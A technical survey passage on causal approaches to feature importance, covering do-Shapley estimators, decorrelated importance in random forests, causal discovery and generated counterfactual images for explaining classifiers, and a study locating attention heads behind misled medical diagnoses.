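*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how such a hidden cause can make an effect impossible to estimate from recorded data. A hidden variable U determines X, so that X = U. In one model, Y = X − U + noise, and in another Y is only noise. X and U always cancel in the first model, so both models produce identical data, in which X and Y are unrelated, and no method can tell from that data which model is correct. But setting X to a value independent of U breaks the cancellation. Raising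 X by 1 then raises Y by 1 in the first model and has no effect in the second.

### Three estimators

Jung and colleagues developed three ways to estimate V(S), for the two special cases with simple formulas.

The weighting estimator applies inverse probability weighting to all the features in S at once. If there are no hidden common causes, each feature in S contributes a factor of one over the probability of its value given all earlier features, and a case's weight is the product of these factors.

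The regression estimator works backwards through the causal order. It predicts the outcome from all the features, fixes the last feature in S at its chosen value, and then predicts that prediction from the features that come earlier. It repeats this until every feature in S is fixed, then averages the final predictions over the data.

The double machine learning (DML) estimator adds the doubly robust correction at each of these steps. All three estimators use separate halves of the data for training and averaging. They add the features one at a time in random orders and average the resulting changes in V, which avoids working through every set of features.

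The weighting estimator's error depends on the error in the probabilities, and the regression estimator's error depends on the error in the regression. For the DML estimator, only the product of these two errors matters. With 10,000 cases, two auxiliary models that are each off by about 0.1 contribute an error of about 0.01, the same order as ordinary sampling error. In general, each model's error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/4) while the final estimate still converges at the usual rate of n^(−1/2).

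Jung and colleagues tested this with three binary features, an outcome equal to 3·V1 + 0.4·V2 + V3 plus noise, and samples of 100 to 1,000 cases. They used three causal diagrams, one of which went beyond the two simple cases. With well-fitted auxiliary models, the three estimators performed about equally well. When they added errors that shrank at the rate n^(−1/4), the DML estimator had the lowest error and the smallest variance. It also converged when they deliberately misspecified either the regression or the probability model. They did not report a test with both misspecified.

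The rank correlation between estimated and true importance was between 0.8 and 1.0 for the DML estimator, depending on the diagram. For conditional Shapley values it was −0.74, −0.28 and 0.52.

Jung and colleagues also ran a larger simulation based on the retention example, with less reassuring results. They changed the equations so that ad spending does affect renewal, and gave need the largest coefficient, 0.9. The DML estimator again had the lowest error of the three, but it was not accurate enough to rank the features. Its average importance scores were 0.13 for bugs reported and 0.12 for both need and ad spending, although the coefficient for bugs was only 0.015. This may be because averaging the sizes of noisy estimates makes even an unimportant feature look important.

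### One causal model for every set

The estimators of Jung and colleagues take a lot of work to apply to complex diagrams, because each set of features can need its own formula and auxiliary models. Parafita and colleagues avoid this by fitting a single structural causal model, which has one equation for each variable. The model follows the assumed diagram and reproduces the distribution of the data. To estimate V(S), they fix the features in S, simulate the rest and average the outcome.

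The fitted equations don't have to match the true ones, because an identifiable effect depends only on the diagram and the distribution of the data. Any fitted model that gets both right gives the same answer. If an effect is not identifiable, such as the effect of discounts when need is hidden, the simulation would still return a number, but that number would depend on arbitrary choices in the fitted equations.

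In a test with five features and 1,000 cases, repeated 30 times, models that fitted the data better generally gave more accurate do-Shapley values. A linear model fitted badly and gave inaccurate values. Flexible neural models did well, even when the causal diagram had one hidden common cause that left the effects identifiable.

The same approach can explain a predictive model. The analyst replaces the real outcome with the model's output, makes the model's inputs its only direct causes, and keeps the equations for how the features affect one another. This would give ad spending a non-zero value for XGBoost's predictions, because the model uses it. For renewal itself, it would give ad spending exactly zero if the diagram had no path from ad spending to renewal, whatever the data showed. A company that wants to find out whether its advertising works has to include that path and estimate the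 effect from the data.

Parafita and colleagues also reduce the number of sets to evaluate. If A affects the outcome only through B, setting both A and B has the same effect as setting B alone, so the two sets share one value of V. On random diagrams with up to 20 features and few arrows, this removed up to about 90% of the evaluations. With 100 features and 1,000 random orders, it shortened the computation from 26 minutes to 21. It saves nothing when every feature affects the outcome directly.

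The single model is convenient, but it has no doubly robust guarantee. An error in one equation can carry over uncorrected into all the variables that depend on it. The method also assumes that the diagram is right.

### Checking single features and computing exact values

Witter and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are identifiable if and only if the effect of setting each feature on its own is identifiable. With eight features, the analyst can therefore find out in advance whether the values are identifiable by checking eight effects instead of up to 256. Earlier users of the method could be partway through a long computation before they discovered a set of features whose effect was unidentifiable.

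In the retention data, the effect of the discount is not identifiable, so by this theorem the do-Shapley values of the features that affect renewal are not identifiable either. This is true even of the economy, whose own effect is the easiest to estimate. Its do-Shapley value averages over sets of features that include the discount, so it depends on the joint effect of the economy and the discount, which cannot be determined from the data without a record of need. A company with these data would do better to estimate the individual effects that it can and leave the others unestimated.

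Witter and colleagues also compute the values exactly by grouping all sets that share a value of V. Each group has a smallest member, an *irreducible* set, in which every feature has a route to the outcome that avoids the others in the set. With d features, the number of irreducible sets grows in proportion to d when the features form a chain, but reaches 2^d when they all affect the outcome directly. The algorithm lists the irreducible sets without going through all 2^d sets, evaluates V once for each, and multiplies it by a weight given by a simple formula. If there are too many irreducible sets, a related method evaluates as many distinct groups as the budget allows and estimates the rest.

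They applied this to 156 real datasets and found that the number of irreducible sets was often far below 2^d. As its budget approached the full number, the approximate method became several orders of magnitude more accurate than earlier ones. "Exact" here describes only the arithmetic. The researchers learned the diagrams and equations from the data and treated them as true, so the experiments do not show that the values are real causal effects.

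### Predicting savings and explaining an effect

A feature can be important for predicting an outcome but of little use for identifying who benefits from an intervention. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, propose a Causal Attribution Score, which applies Shapley values to the effects of a chosen set of interventions and converts them into shares. They also compare a variant for ordinary features with SHAP on 9,915 cases from a 1991 US survey. The outcome is net financial assets, and the intervention is eligibility for a 401(k), a retirement savings plan offered by employers.

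For the predictive ranking, they trained a random forest to predict assets and computed its SHAP values. For the causal ranking, they calculated a cross-fitted, doubly robust score for the effect of eligibility in each case. They then trained a second random forest to predict how this effect varied with nine features, and computed its SHAP values.

| Rank | Predicting assets | Explaining variation in the effect of eligibility |
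|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income (32%) | Income (40%) |
| 2 | Individual retirement account (30%) | Age (16%) |
| 3 | Age (14%) | Education (10%) |

Having an individual retirement account, which is separate from a 401(k), falls from second place to seventh. The two rankings have different estimands, so the drop does not show that its SHAP rank was too high. The first ranking divides up predicted assets, and people with such an account tend to have more assets. The second divides up differences in the estimated effect of 401(k) eligibility, which seem to depend little on having the account. Neither ranking measures how opening an account would change a person's assets.

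The causal ranking is also less certain than the predictive one because it explains an estimated effect instead of an observed outcome. When Georgiades and Varnava repeated the estimation with five random splits, the estimated effect for one typical person averaged $7,218, with a standard deviation of $1,821. Their intervals for the shares do not account for this variation, so the exact drop from second to seventh is not very reliable.

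## Correlated features in random forests: reweighting the data to separate them

Correlated features can mislead a random forest even when the data include every cause of the outcome. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, simulate 1,000 cases with five features and the outcome

Y = X1 + X2 + noise

The other three features have no influence on Y, but each has a correlation of 0.8 with every other feature. A random forest correctly ranks X1 and X2 highest if their correlation with each other is also 0.8, but it ranks the three irrelevant features above them if that correlation is only 0.5.

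The ranking uses *mean decrease in impurity*, which adds up how much the splits on each feature reduce the squared error of the trees' predictions. This score uses only training cases, so extrapolation, which inflates permutation importance, is not to blame. The cause is the way trees grow. At each node, the algorithm picks the single split that reduces the error most, which favours features that predict Y well on their own. All five features have variance 1, so we can calculate how much of the variance of Y each one explains alone:

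| Correlation of X1 and X2 | X1 (or X2) alone | X3 alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 64% |

When X1 and X2 are only loosely related, they provide little information about each other, while X3 provides a lot about both. A linear regression on all five features would avoid this error because it estimates the coefficients together.

### Weights that make one feature independent of the rest

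Fröhlich and colleagues correct the ranking by reweighting the training data, using the same ratio as the correction of Whitehouse and colleagues for SHAP values. For a case with value x of the feature of interest and values z of all the others, the weight is

w(x, z) = p(x)·p(z) / p(x, z) = p(x) / p(x | z)

Multiplying the frequency p(x, z) by this weight gives p(x)·p(z), so in the weighted data x no longer predicts any other feature. The other features keep their correlations with each other. Since p(x | z) is the propensity score, these are inverse probability weights multiplied by p(x), which makes their average 1. In the two-input example, where the inputs agree in 80% of cases, the weights are again 0.625 when the inputs agree and 2.5 when they differ.

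Fröhlich and colleagues use the same frequencies in two small examples. In the first, f = x1, so x2 has no effect. But the average output is 0.2 where x2 = 0 and 0.8 where x2 = 1, which makes x2 look important. After weighting, the average is 0.5 in both groups. In the second, f = 5·x1 − 3·x2, and correlation hides the effect of x2. The average output is 1 whether x2 is 0 or 1, so splitting on x2 would not reduce the error. After weighting, the average is 2.5 where x2 = 0 and −0.5 where x2 = 1, which reveals the effect of −3.

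These weighted averages match the adjustment formula with all the other features as the adjustment set. In the opening example, when the data are weighted for each feature in turn, X1 and X2 each explain a third of the variance of Y, and X3 explains none.

### Reweighting inside each tree

Fröhlich and colleagues' *local sample weighting* applies these weights while the forest is growing. At each node, for each candidate feature, it estimates the weights that make the feature independent of the others among the cases in that node, then finds the best split under those weights. The weighted error before splitting differs between features, so the method compares relative reductions in error. It estimates p(x | z) with a logistic regression for discrete features and a linear regression with normal errors for continuous ones.

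Some weights can be very large. For two normally distributed features with correlation ρ, the effective sample size in a large dataset approaches this share of the cases:

√(1 − 4ρ²) / (1 − ρ²)

The share is 88% for ρ = 0.3 and 71% for ρ = 0.4. The formula does not apply from ρ = 0.5 upwards, because the weights have infinite variance and the share falls towards zero as the dataset grows. With correlations of 0.8, as in the opening example, the full weights would make the result depend on a few unusual cases.

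Fröhlich and colleagues therefore set a minimum effective sample size. If the weights fall short of it, the method caps the largest ones and spreads the excess evenly over the other cases. For f = x1 + 3·x2, where the true effect of x1 is 1, the minimum works as follows:

| Minimum effective sample size | Weight if inputs agree | Weight if inputs differ | Estimated effect of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
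| 100% | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 80% | 0.75 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 64% or less | 0.625 | 2.5 | 1 |

A high minimum keeps more data but leaves more of the correlation. In a simulation with ten features, lowering the minimum from 80% towards 1% made the importance scores a much better guide to the real causes and slightly reduced predictive accuracy. In practice, an analyst can measure only the accuracy, and tuning for it would favour a high minimum and so bring back the original problem.

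### Better rankings, but of a different forest

In their main simulations, Fröhlich and colleagues set the minimum at 25%. X1 and X2 had a correlation of 0.4 with each other and 0.8 with an irrelevant X3. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every feature with an effect ranks above every feature without one. For Y = X1 + X2 plus a little noise, with 100 features in total, the average scores were:

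| Type of feature | Cases | Ordinary forest | Reweighted forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | 500 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| Discrete | 5,000 | 0.417 | 0.999 |
| Continuous | 500 | 0.417 | 0.547 |
| Continuous | 5,000 | 0.417 | 0.656 |

The score is 0.417 when X3 ranks first and the two real causes rank second and third, so the ordinary forest apparently made this mistake in almost every run. For discrete features, reweighting nearly always corrected the mistake with 5,000 cases but never with 500. For continuous features it helped only partly, probably because full weights for normal features with a correlation of 0.8 are so extreme that the minimum overrides much of the correction.

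When the real causes were in separate groups of correlated features, both forests ranked them almost perfectly. On new data from the same distribution, the forests' shares of variance explained (R²) never differed by more than 0.018. On data with independent features, the reweighted forest often did better. For Y = X1 + X2 with 5,000 cases, reweighting raised R² from 0.600 to 0.787 for discrete features and from 0.445 to 0.668 for continuous ones.

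The same idea works for neural networks, which train on small batches of cases. Before each step, the method picks one feature at random, favouring those that currently affect the network's output most, and draws a batch using that feature's weights. In simulations with 1,000 features and 50,000 cases, the method had little room to improve on the ordinary network, which already scored at least 0.999 for two of the three formulas tested. For the third, which contained interactions, reweighting raised the score from 0.970 to 0.983.

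Reweighting during training produces a new model. Its importance scores may be a better guide to what drives the outcome, but they do not explain a forest already in use. If an existing forest splits mostly on X3, ranking X3 first describes that forest correctly.

### Removing correlation from the importance score

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, change the definition of importance instead of the training. They start from LOCO ("leave out covariates"), which measures how much worse the best possible prediction becomes without a feature. With μ(X, Z) for the average outcome given the feature X and the other features Z, and μ(Z) for the average given Z alone,

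LOCO = E[(μ(X, Z) − μ(Z))²]

If X enters linearly with coefficient β, this equals β²·Var(X | Z), where Var(X | Z) is the same remaining variance that limits conditional permutation importance. With β = 1, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, it is only 0.0975. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) attributes the drop to retraining, which produces the compensation effect that Hooker and Mentch describe. It does not argue that either kind of importance is preferable.

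Verdinelli and Wasserman's *decorrelated* version asks what LOCO would be if X and Z were independent but the regression function stayed the same:

ψ = ∫∫ (μ(x, z) − μ₀(z))² p(x) p(z) dx dz, where μ₀(z) = ∫ μ(x, z) p(x) dx

In a linear model this is β²·Var(X), which stays at 1 whatever the correlation and is exactly half of the ordinary permutation importance. The difference is that Verdinelli and Wasserman define it for the true regression function and try to construct a confidence interval for it.

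They criticize Shapley values out of the same concern. If d features are perfect copies and the outcome is β times one of them plus noise, Shapley values for explained variance give each copy β²/d. The feature in the outcome's formula would have a decorrelated importance of β², with an infinitely wide confidence interval. That width seems right, since nobody could tell from any data which copy matters.

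### Why the decorrelated score is hard to estimate

The simplest estimate inserts a fitted regression and fitted densities into the definition of ψ, but it inherits their errors directly. The *one-step estimator* adds the average over the cases of

∫ δ(x, Z)² p(x) dx + ∫ δ(X, z)² p(z) dz + 2·w(X, Z)·δ(X, Z)·(Y − μ(X, Z)) − 2ψ

where δ(x, z) = μ(x, z) − μ₀(z). The two integrals correct for errors in the densities. The third term corrects the regression by multiplying its errors by the density-ratio weight.

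In the two-input example, the true value for x1 is 0.25. If the densities are right but the fitted regression has a coefficient of 0.9 for x1 instead of 1, the simple estimate is 0.2025 and the one-step estimate is 0.2475. Verdinelli and Wasserman also derive a variant by setting the average of the expression above to zero and solving for ψ, and they list this formula for their implementation. Here it gives 0.225, so it removes only about half of the simple estimate's error.

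The usual confidence interval is valid only if the errors in the regression and the densities both shrink faster than n^(−1/4). Correct densities can't make up for a bad regression, since if the fitted regression ignored x1, δ and the estimate would both be zero.

The larger problem is sparse data. μ₀(z) averages the regression over every value of X, including values that rarely occur with that z. Suppose the features are normal with a correlation of 0.95. When Z is at its mean, 95% of cases have an X within 0.61 standard deviations of the mean of X. More than half of the X values used in the average lie outside that range, where the fitted regression has to extrapolate.

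Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore propose substitutes:

- Drop every feature in Z whose correlation with X exceeds 0.5, then compute LOCO. This is risky if the dropped features matter. In the two-input example the correlation is 0.6, so x2 would go, and the importance of x1 would come out as 1.96 instead of 0.25.
- Assume that X enters linearly, estimate β by regressing residuals on residuals, and report β²·Var(X). The estimate of β is doubly robust.
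- Allow X to interact with the features in Z as well.

They tested all of these 100 times on each of four formulas, with 10,000 cases per run. The table shows how often the confidence interval contained the true value for the original estimator and for the substitute with interactions. The auxiliary regressions were either additive models, which add up one curve per feature, or random forests.

| Outcome, apart from noise | Original, additive | Original, forests | Interactions, additive | Interactions, forests |
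|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2·X³ | 79% | 75% | 97% | 30% |
| 2·X1·X2 | 88% | 0% | 92% | 91% |
| X²·(X + 7/5) + (25/9)·Z² | 20% | 21% | 98% | 85% |
| 2·X² + X·Z1 | 83% | 5% | 85% | 100% |

The substitute with interactions did best overall, but it failed badly in one setting here, and with linear auxiliary regressions its intervals never contained the true value for the last formula. Sparse data cannot explain every failure of the original estimator, because its intervals contained the true value only about a fifth of the time in the third row, where X and Z are independent. The incomplete correction may partly explain this.

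In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) called correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain" because it creates other forms of bias. They recommended a slightly modified LOCO.

### Making all features independent at once

Research on *stable learning* uses similar weights, but to predict well when the test data differ from the training data in unknown ways. In *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020) divide features into stable ones, which affect the outcome in the same way everywhere, and unstable ones, which don't affect the outcome but may correlate with it or with the stable features. A linear model that lacks a needed curve or interaction can use a correlated unstable feature in its place, and then predicts poorly wherever the correlation changes.

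Their remedy is to make every feature independent of every other. One suitable weight is

w(x) = p(x1)·p(x2)·…·p(xp) / p(x1, x2, …, xp)

This ratio is hard to estimate with many features, so their algorithm searches for weights that bring all the pairwise covariances close to zero while fitting a weighted regression. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (Yu, Cui and colleagues, 2022) describes another approach, which trains a classifier to tell real cases from artificial ones with independent features and derives the weights from its predictions.

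Global weighting needs far more data than weighting for one feature at a time. Yu and colleagues point out that perfect independence is almost impossible to achieve in a finite sample, and that separating strongly correlated stable features can sharply reduce the effective sample size. They therefore add a penalty that removes features from the model, and stop decorrelating pairs in which both features are probably stable. This makes sense for prediction, because a correlation between two real causes does no harm if the model uses both correctly. It is less suitable for explanation, because the importance of the two features may remain mixed.

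### Reweighting a model's recorded inputs and outputs

In *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, Khademi and Honavar (2020) apply weighting to the output of a trained model, whereas the weighting methods above aim to learn about the outcome. They record the model's inputs and outputs, treat one input at a time as the treatment and the rest as confounders, and estimate the treatment's effect on the output.

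Most of their inputs are continuous, so the propensity score becomes a density, which is easy to get wrong. Some of the six methods they compare therefore use *covariate balancing*, which chooses the weights so that the treatment has little or no weighted correlation with the other inputs.

The first test used a neural network and 1,000 simulated cases with 12 features. The first three features were all near 1 in one class and all near −1 in the other, and the remaining nine were random. All six methods found highly significant effects for the first three features, but the estimated sizes differed, ranging from 0.62 to 2.53 for the first feature. The obvious problem is a lack of overlap, because the data contain practically no cases in which one of the three features is high and another is low.

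Khademi and Honavar report that none of the methods found an effect for the other nine features. But in their results, the twelfth feature has a P-value of 0.04 under four of the six methods, below their threshold of 0.05. With nine irrelevant features, at least one such false positive is fairly likely.

Their second network predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from age, gender and 16 measurements of the patient's voice. The estimated effect of age was similar under every method, between 15.2 and 16.8. The estimated effect of jitter RAP, a measure of pitch variation, was significantly negative under three methods and significantly positive under a fourth, with estimates from about −4,800 to 23,800. Another of the 16 measurements is by definition three times jitter RAP, so the data cannot show what changing only one of them would do.

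Querying the network would give a definite answer even here, but that answer would describe the network's response to a voice recording that cannot exist. Khademi and Honavar assume that they can query the model, so weighting mainly adds estimation error when the question is what each input does to the output. Weighting would be more useful to an analyst who has only a log of past inputs and outputs.

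### Total explainability

For real outcomes, Zhang and Gao (2026), in *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability*, measure importance as a share of variance. The *total explainability* of a factor W is

Var(Y(W) − Y(W′)) / (2·Var(Y))

Here Y(W) is the outcome with the factor's actual value, and Y(W′) is the outcome the same case would have had with a new value drawn at random and the other factors unchanged. Zhang and Gao assume that the factors are independent and that the noise is additive. Under these assumptions, total explainability equals LOCO divided by the variance of Y, and decorrelation makes no difference.

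Experiments can guarantee this independence. Zhang and Gao reanalysed a survey experiment in which 1,396 people chose between pairs of immigrant profiles with randomised attributes. The immigrant's job plans explained 8.8% of the variance in the choices, and education and profession together explained 5.8%. Gender explained an estimated 0.1%, which was not distinguishable from zero.

For data without randomisation, Zhang and Gao extend the definition to include covariates. The factors must be unconfounded and independent of one another given the covariates, and a factor's new value is drawn from its distribution among cases with the same covariates. Drawing the value this way brings back the shrinkage that decorrelated importance was meant to remove. In the two-input example, with x2 as the covariate, the total explainability of x1 is 0.16 / 3.4, or about 4.7%. If the inputs agreed in 99%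 of cases, it would be about 0.2%, although setting x1 to 1 instead of 0 would still raise the outcome by 1. Low explainability can therefore mean that the factor has little effect or that it rarely varies once the covariates are known.

The independence condition is also hard to meet. If an analyst treats the three irrelevant features in the opening example as covariates, the condition fails because X1 and X2 have a correlation of about −0.91 given those features. Zhang and Gao note that their measures generally cannot be determined from the data when the factors are dependent.

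### Missing causes and mediators

Even perfect weights make a feature independent only of the features in the data. Suppose that X2 is missing from the opening example. The best prediction of Y from the remaining features is then about

0.09·X1 + 0.59·(X3 + X4 + X5)

Reweighting the data to make each feature independent of the other recorded features would give these coefficients as the estimated effects. The irrelevant features would again rank above X1, this time because of omitted variable bias.

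Weighting can also remove too much. Fröhlich and colleagues call X3 a noise feature because changing it while X1 and X2 stay fixed does not change the expected outcome. But suppose X3 comes first in the causal order and shares no hidden cause with the other variables. Raising X3 by 1 would then raise X1 and X2 by 0.8 each, and Y by 1.6. Weighting that makes X3 independent of X1 and X2 removes this entire effect, because X1 and X2 mediate it. The ordinary forest, which ranks X3 above X1, would be the better guide for someone deciding which feature to change.

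An analyst who knows the causal order can avoid this by weighting a feature only against variables that satisfy the back-door criterion. Local weighting makes this easy because it already uses a chosen list of adjustment features for each target. Fröhlich and colleagues choose up to ten features that rank highly in an initial forest and correlate with the target, a rule that selects mediators and colliders as readily as confounders.

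## Image classifiers: features that are not inputs and causes that are not recorded

Leaving out a cause is hard to avoid when an explanation uses features that are not the model's inputs. For example, someone may want to know whether a network that identifies birds in photographs would change its answer if a bird's wings were red instead of brown. The network's inputs are pixels, so testing this requires making a version of the image with red wings, which means deciding what happens to the shading and the feather pattern.

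The alternative is to compare existing photographs of red-winged and brown-winged birds, which also differ in other ways. Adjusting for the pixels doesn't help, because they are mediators through which wing colour has all its effect on the prediction. Adjusting for the other labelled attributes works only if they include every common cause of wing colour and the prediction, or at least block the influence of any that are missing. If red-winged birds tend to appear against green leaves and nobody labelled the background, the estimated effect of wing colour will include some of the background's effect. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, call this *induced* unmeasured confounding, since there is no unmeasured confounding between the pixels and the output until the prediction is explained in terms of attributes.

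### A shape that the classifier ignores

Sani and colleagues simulate images that contain circles, triangles, horizontal bars and vertical bars. A neural network detects the shapes, and a logistic regression uses the detections to predict a binary label. With the coefficients they report, the prediction is 1 only if the image has both kinds of bar. Triangles don't affect the prediction, but they are more common in images with a horizontal bar.

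Suppose the annotators label every shape except the horizontal bars. If we calculate from the simulation's probabilities and assume perfect detection, the prediction is 1 for about 62% of images with a triangle and 22% of those without, a gap of roughly 40 percentage points. Adjusting for circles and vertical bars reduces the gap to about 14 points. The true effect is zero, so the remaining gap comes from the unlabelled horizontal bars.

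### Causal discovery with hidden common causes

Sani and colleagues' method, published in a journal in 2025, adds the model's prediction to the table of labelled attributes as another variable. They then run *causal discovery*, which uses patterns of independence in the data to work out which causal diagrams are possible. Their algorithm, Fast Causal Inference (FCI), allows for hidden common causes. It first links every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that are independent given some set of the others, and then determines as many arrow directions as it can. The only background knowledge they add is that the prediction can't cause the attributes, since a classifier's output doesn't alter the photograph.

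The result is a *partial ancestral graph*, in which the link between an attribute A and the prediction Ŷ has one of these forms:

| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → Ŷ | A is a cause of the prediction, directly or through other features |
| A ↔ Ŷ | A is not a cause, but shares a hidden common cause with the prediction |
| A o→ Ŷ | A may be a cause, but a hidden common cause could explain the association |
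| None | A has no direct link to the prediction, but may still affect it through other attributes |

In the shapes example, FCI correctly concludes that triangles do not cause the prediction, even though the horizontal bars are missing from its data. It reaches this conclusion using the circles, which make triangles more likely. If triangles affected the prediction, circles should be associated with it too, but they are not. Among images with a triangle, however, we can calculate that the prediction is 1 for about 67% of those without a circle and 55% of those with one. This pattern arises when triangles are a collider, meaning a common effect of circles and of something hidden that also influences the prediction. FCI therefore draws a two-headed arrow between triangles and the prediction, and marks vertical bars as a possible cause.

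Without the circle labels, FCI could not have ruled out triangles as a cause. The graph's usefulness therefore depends on which attributes the annotators chose, and many links may remain ambiguous. The graph also gives no effect sizes, so an analyst who needs one has to estimate it, or at least bound the error that an omitted attribute could cause.

### Birds and chest X-rays

The method also relies on faithfulness, so an attribute whose effects through two routes cancel exactly could look irrelevant. It also needs correct results from the independence tests. Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes (2025), in *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery*, describe FCI as correct in theory but "fragile in practice". FCI tests whether each pair of variables is independent given many different sets of other variables, and one mistaken finding of independence deletes the link between them. Such mistakes are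 more likely when dependences are weak.

Both problems could affect Sani and colleagues' test on bird photographs. They used 2,489 of 3,538 images to train a network to distinguish nine groups of birds, such as gulls and woodpeckers. It classified 87% of the 529 test images correctly. They condensed 312 labels into 26 attributes and ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the data, conditioning on at most four variables at a time. Even with that limit, there are up to 15,276 possible conditioning sets for each pair of an attribute and the prediction.

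FCI most consistently identified wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape as causes or possible causes. Wing colour was not among them, but this is weak evidence that the network does not use it. Sixteen of the 26 attributes describe the colour of some part of the bird, so the tests may drop wing colour because other colours carry nearly the same information. The colour categories are also broad, with blue, yellow and red in a single group.

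The second dataset had 120 chest X-rays from patients with pneumonia and 120 from controls. Labels for seven findings came from radiologists' reports. The network correctly classified about 75% of 55 test images. The possible causes that were most stable across 100 resampled datasets were atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), effusion (fluid around the lung) and infiltration (abnormal material in the lung tissue). Sani and colleagues find this reassuring because all three are clinically relevant to pneumonia.

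The study used only controls whose reports listed no findings, so in these data every finding occurs only in pneumonia patients. Any common finding will be associated with the prediction of a reasonably accurate network, whether or not the network uses it. The stability scores also count "possible cause" links together with definite ones, so a high score does not rule out a hidden common cause.

Sani and colleagues also applied SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction, to the same networks. Both methods highlighted regions of the image, such as the bird's body or large parts of the lung. A highlighted wing doesn't show whether its shape, pattern or colour mattered, so attributes are clearly more informative than regions here. But the comparison doesn't show that FCI found the right attributes, because it was only visual and nobody knows the true causes of these networks'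 predictions.

### Generating the missing image

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, take the other route and try to produce the image that the analyst lacks. They define the *causal concept effect* of a binary attribute C on a classifier f as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where I is an image from some image-generating process. The effect is relative to that process, which could be the natural one or a rule such as pasting a fixed picture of a car into a scene. The definition assumes that someone can change C and leave all other attributes alone, which is impossible if two attributes exclude each other. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) instead uses a causal model of the attributes, so that changing one also changes those that depend on it. Making a face older could then also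 turn its hair grey.

Goyal and colleagues doubt that adjustment can work for natural images, because nobody can list all the confounders. They instead train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. The network also takes the attribute and the class as inputs. Decoding the same code with the attribute switched on and then off gives a pair of images. The difference in the classifier's output within each pair, averaged over many pairs, estimates the attribute's effect on that output.

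They tested this on images for which they could make the change exactly. In one dataset, the classifier had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the attribute was whether the bar was red or green. In another, it had to tell bathrooms from showers, and the attribute was an object pasted into the scene. They trained classifiers on data in which the attribute was more common in one class than in the other. TCAV, in the last column, is an earlier method that measures how a classifier's output changes when its internal representation moves along a direction associated with the attribute.

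| Attribute | Share of each class with it | True effect | Generated pairs | Observational difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Red bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

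In the first row, the classifier ignores colour, but its average output still differs by 0.21 between red and green bars. If the classes are equally large, a perfect classifier that looked only at orientation would show a difference of 0.20 in these data and 0.98 in the third row. The observational difference therefore mostly reflects the dataset. TCAV scores are not changes in probability, so their sizes can't be compared directly with the true effects, but a score of 0.76 for a colour that the classifier ignores is clearly misleading.

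For coloured handwritten digits, the observational difference was about 1.6 to 2.1 times the true effect, while estimates from the generated pairs were within about 5% of it.

A second version of the method encodes a real image, decodes it with the attribute flipped, and compares the result with the original. It did much worse on the bars, estimating an effect of 0.04 in the second row, where the true effect is 0.39. This may be because the real and generated images differ in more than the attribute.

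The main weakness is that the autoencoder learns from the same confounded data as the classifier. If bicycles usually appear with cars, it may add a car when generating a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that changing the class itself has a large effect and that changing a random label has almost none. Their digit model passed both checks, with an effect of 0.152 for the class, out of a possible 0.2 or so, and 0.003 for the random label. They say that passing doesn't prove an estimate correct. On photographs of celebrities, their estimates for blonde hair were close to those from StarGAN, another image generator, but the two generators could share errors.

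In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) combine image generation with covariate adjustment. They generate grids of faces that vary in chosen attributes, such as skin tone and hair length. Human annotators then record how each face looks, and covariate adjustment corrects for attributes that the generator changed by accident. They used this method to test two gender classifiers. The classifiers had appeared biased by gender and skin colour in tests on ordinary photographs, but in tests on the generated faces they appeared biased by gender, hair length, age and facial hair. In the photographs, hair length was correlated with skin colour, and almost no light-skinned women had short hair.

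The original disparity still matters. If a classifier fails more often on dark-skinned women, the errors harm them even if the cause is hair length. But knowing the cause helps developers decide which images to add to the training data.

Newer image generators have reduced the problem of unwanted changes but not eliminated it. *Causal-Adapter* (2025), which edits faces with a diffusion model, needed extra training terms to reliably separate beards from sex. *OCCAM* (2026) avoids part of the problem by only removing things from an image, then measuring how the classifier's scores change. For text, people can write the altered versions themselves.

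### Confounded activations inside a network

The same confounding can occur when the feature of interest is a component of the network. In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study medical vision-language models, which answer questions about images such as X-rays. A misleading sentence in the prompt can make such a model change a correct diagnosis, and the researchers want to find the attention heads responsible. Attention heads are small components that move information between parts of the input, and a model can have over a thousand of them.

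A head that is especially active when the model makes the error could still play no part in it, because an ambiguous image could both activate the head and make the model easier to mislead. Zhu and colleagues therefore run the model twice on the same image and question, with and without the misleading sentence. They copy a layer's activations from the clean run into the misled run and measure how far the preference for the wrong answer falls. Within the layers where this has the largest effect, they switch off one head at a time and select heads whose removal reduces the error but does little harm to answers on clean inputs.

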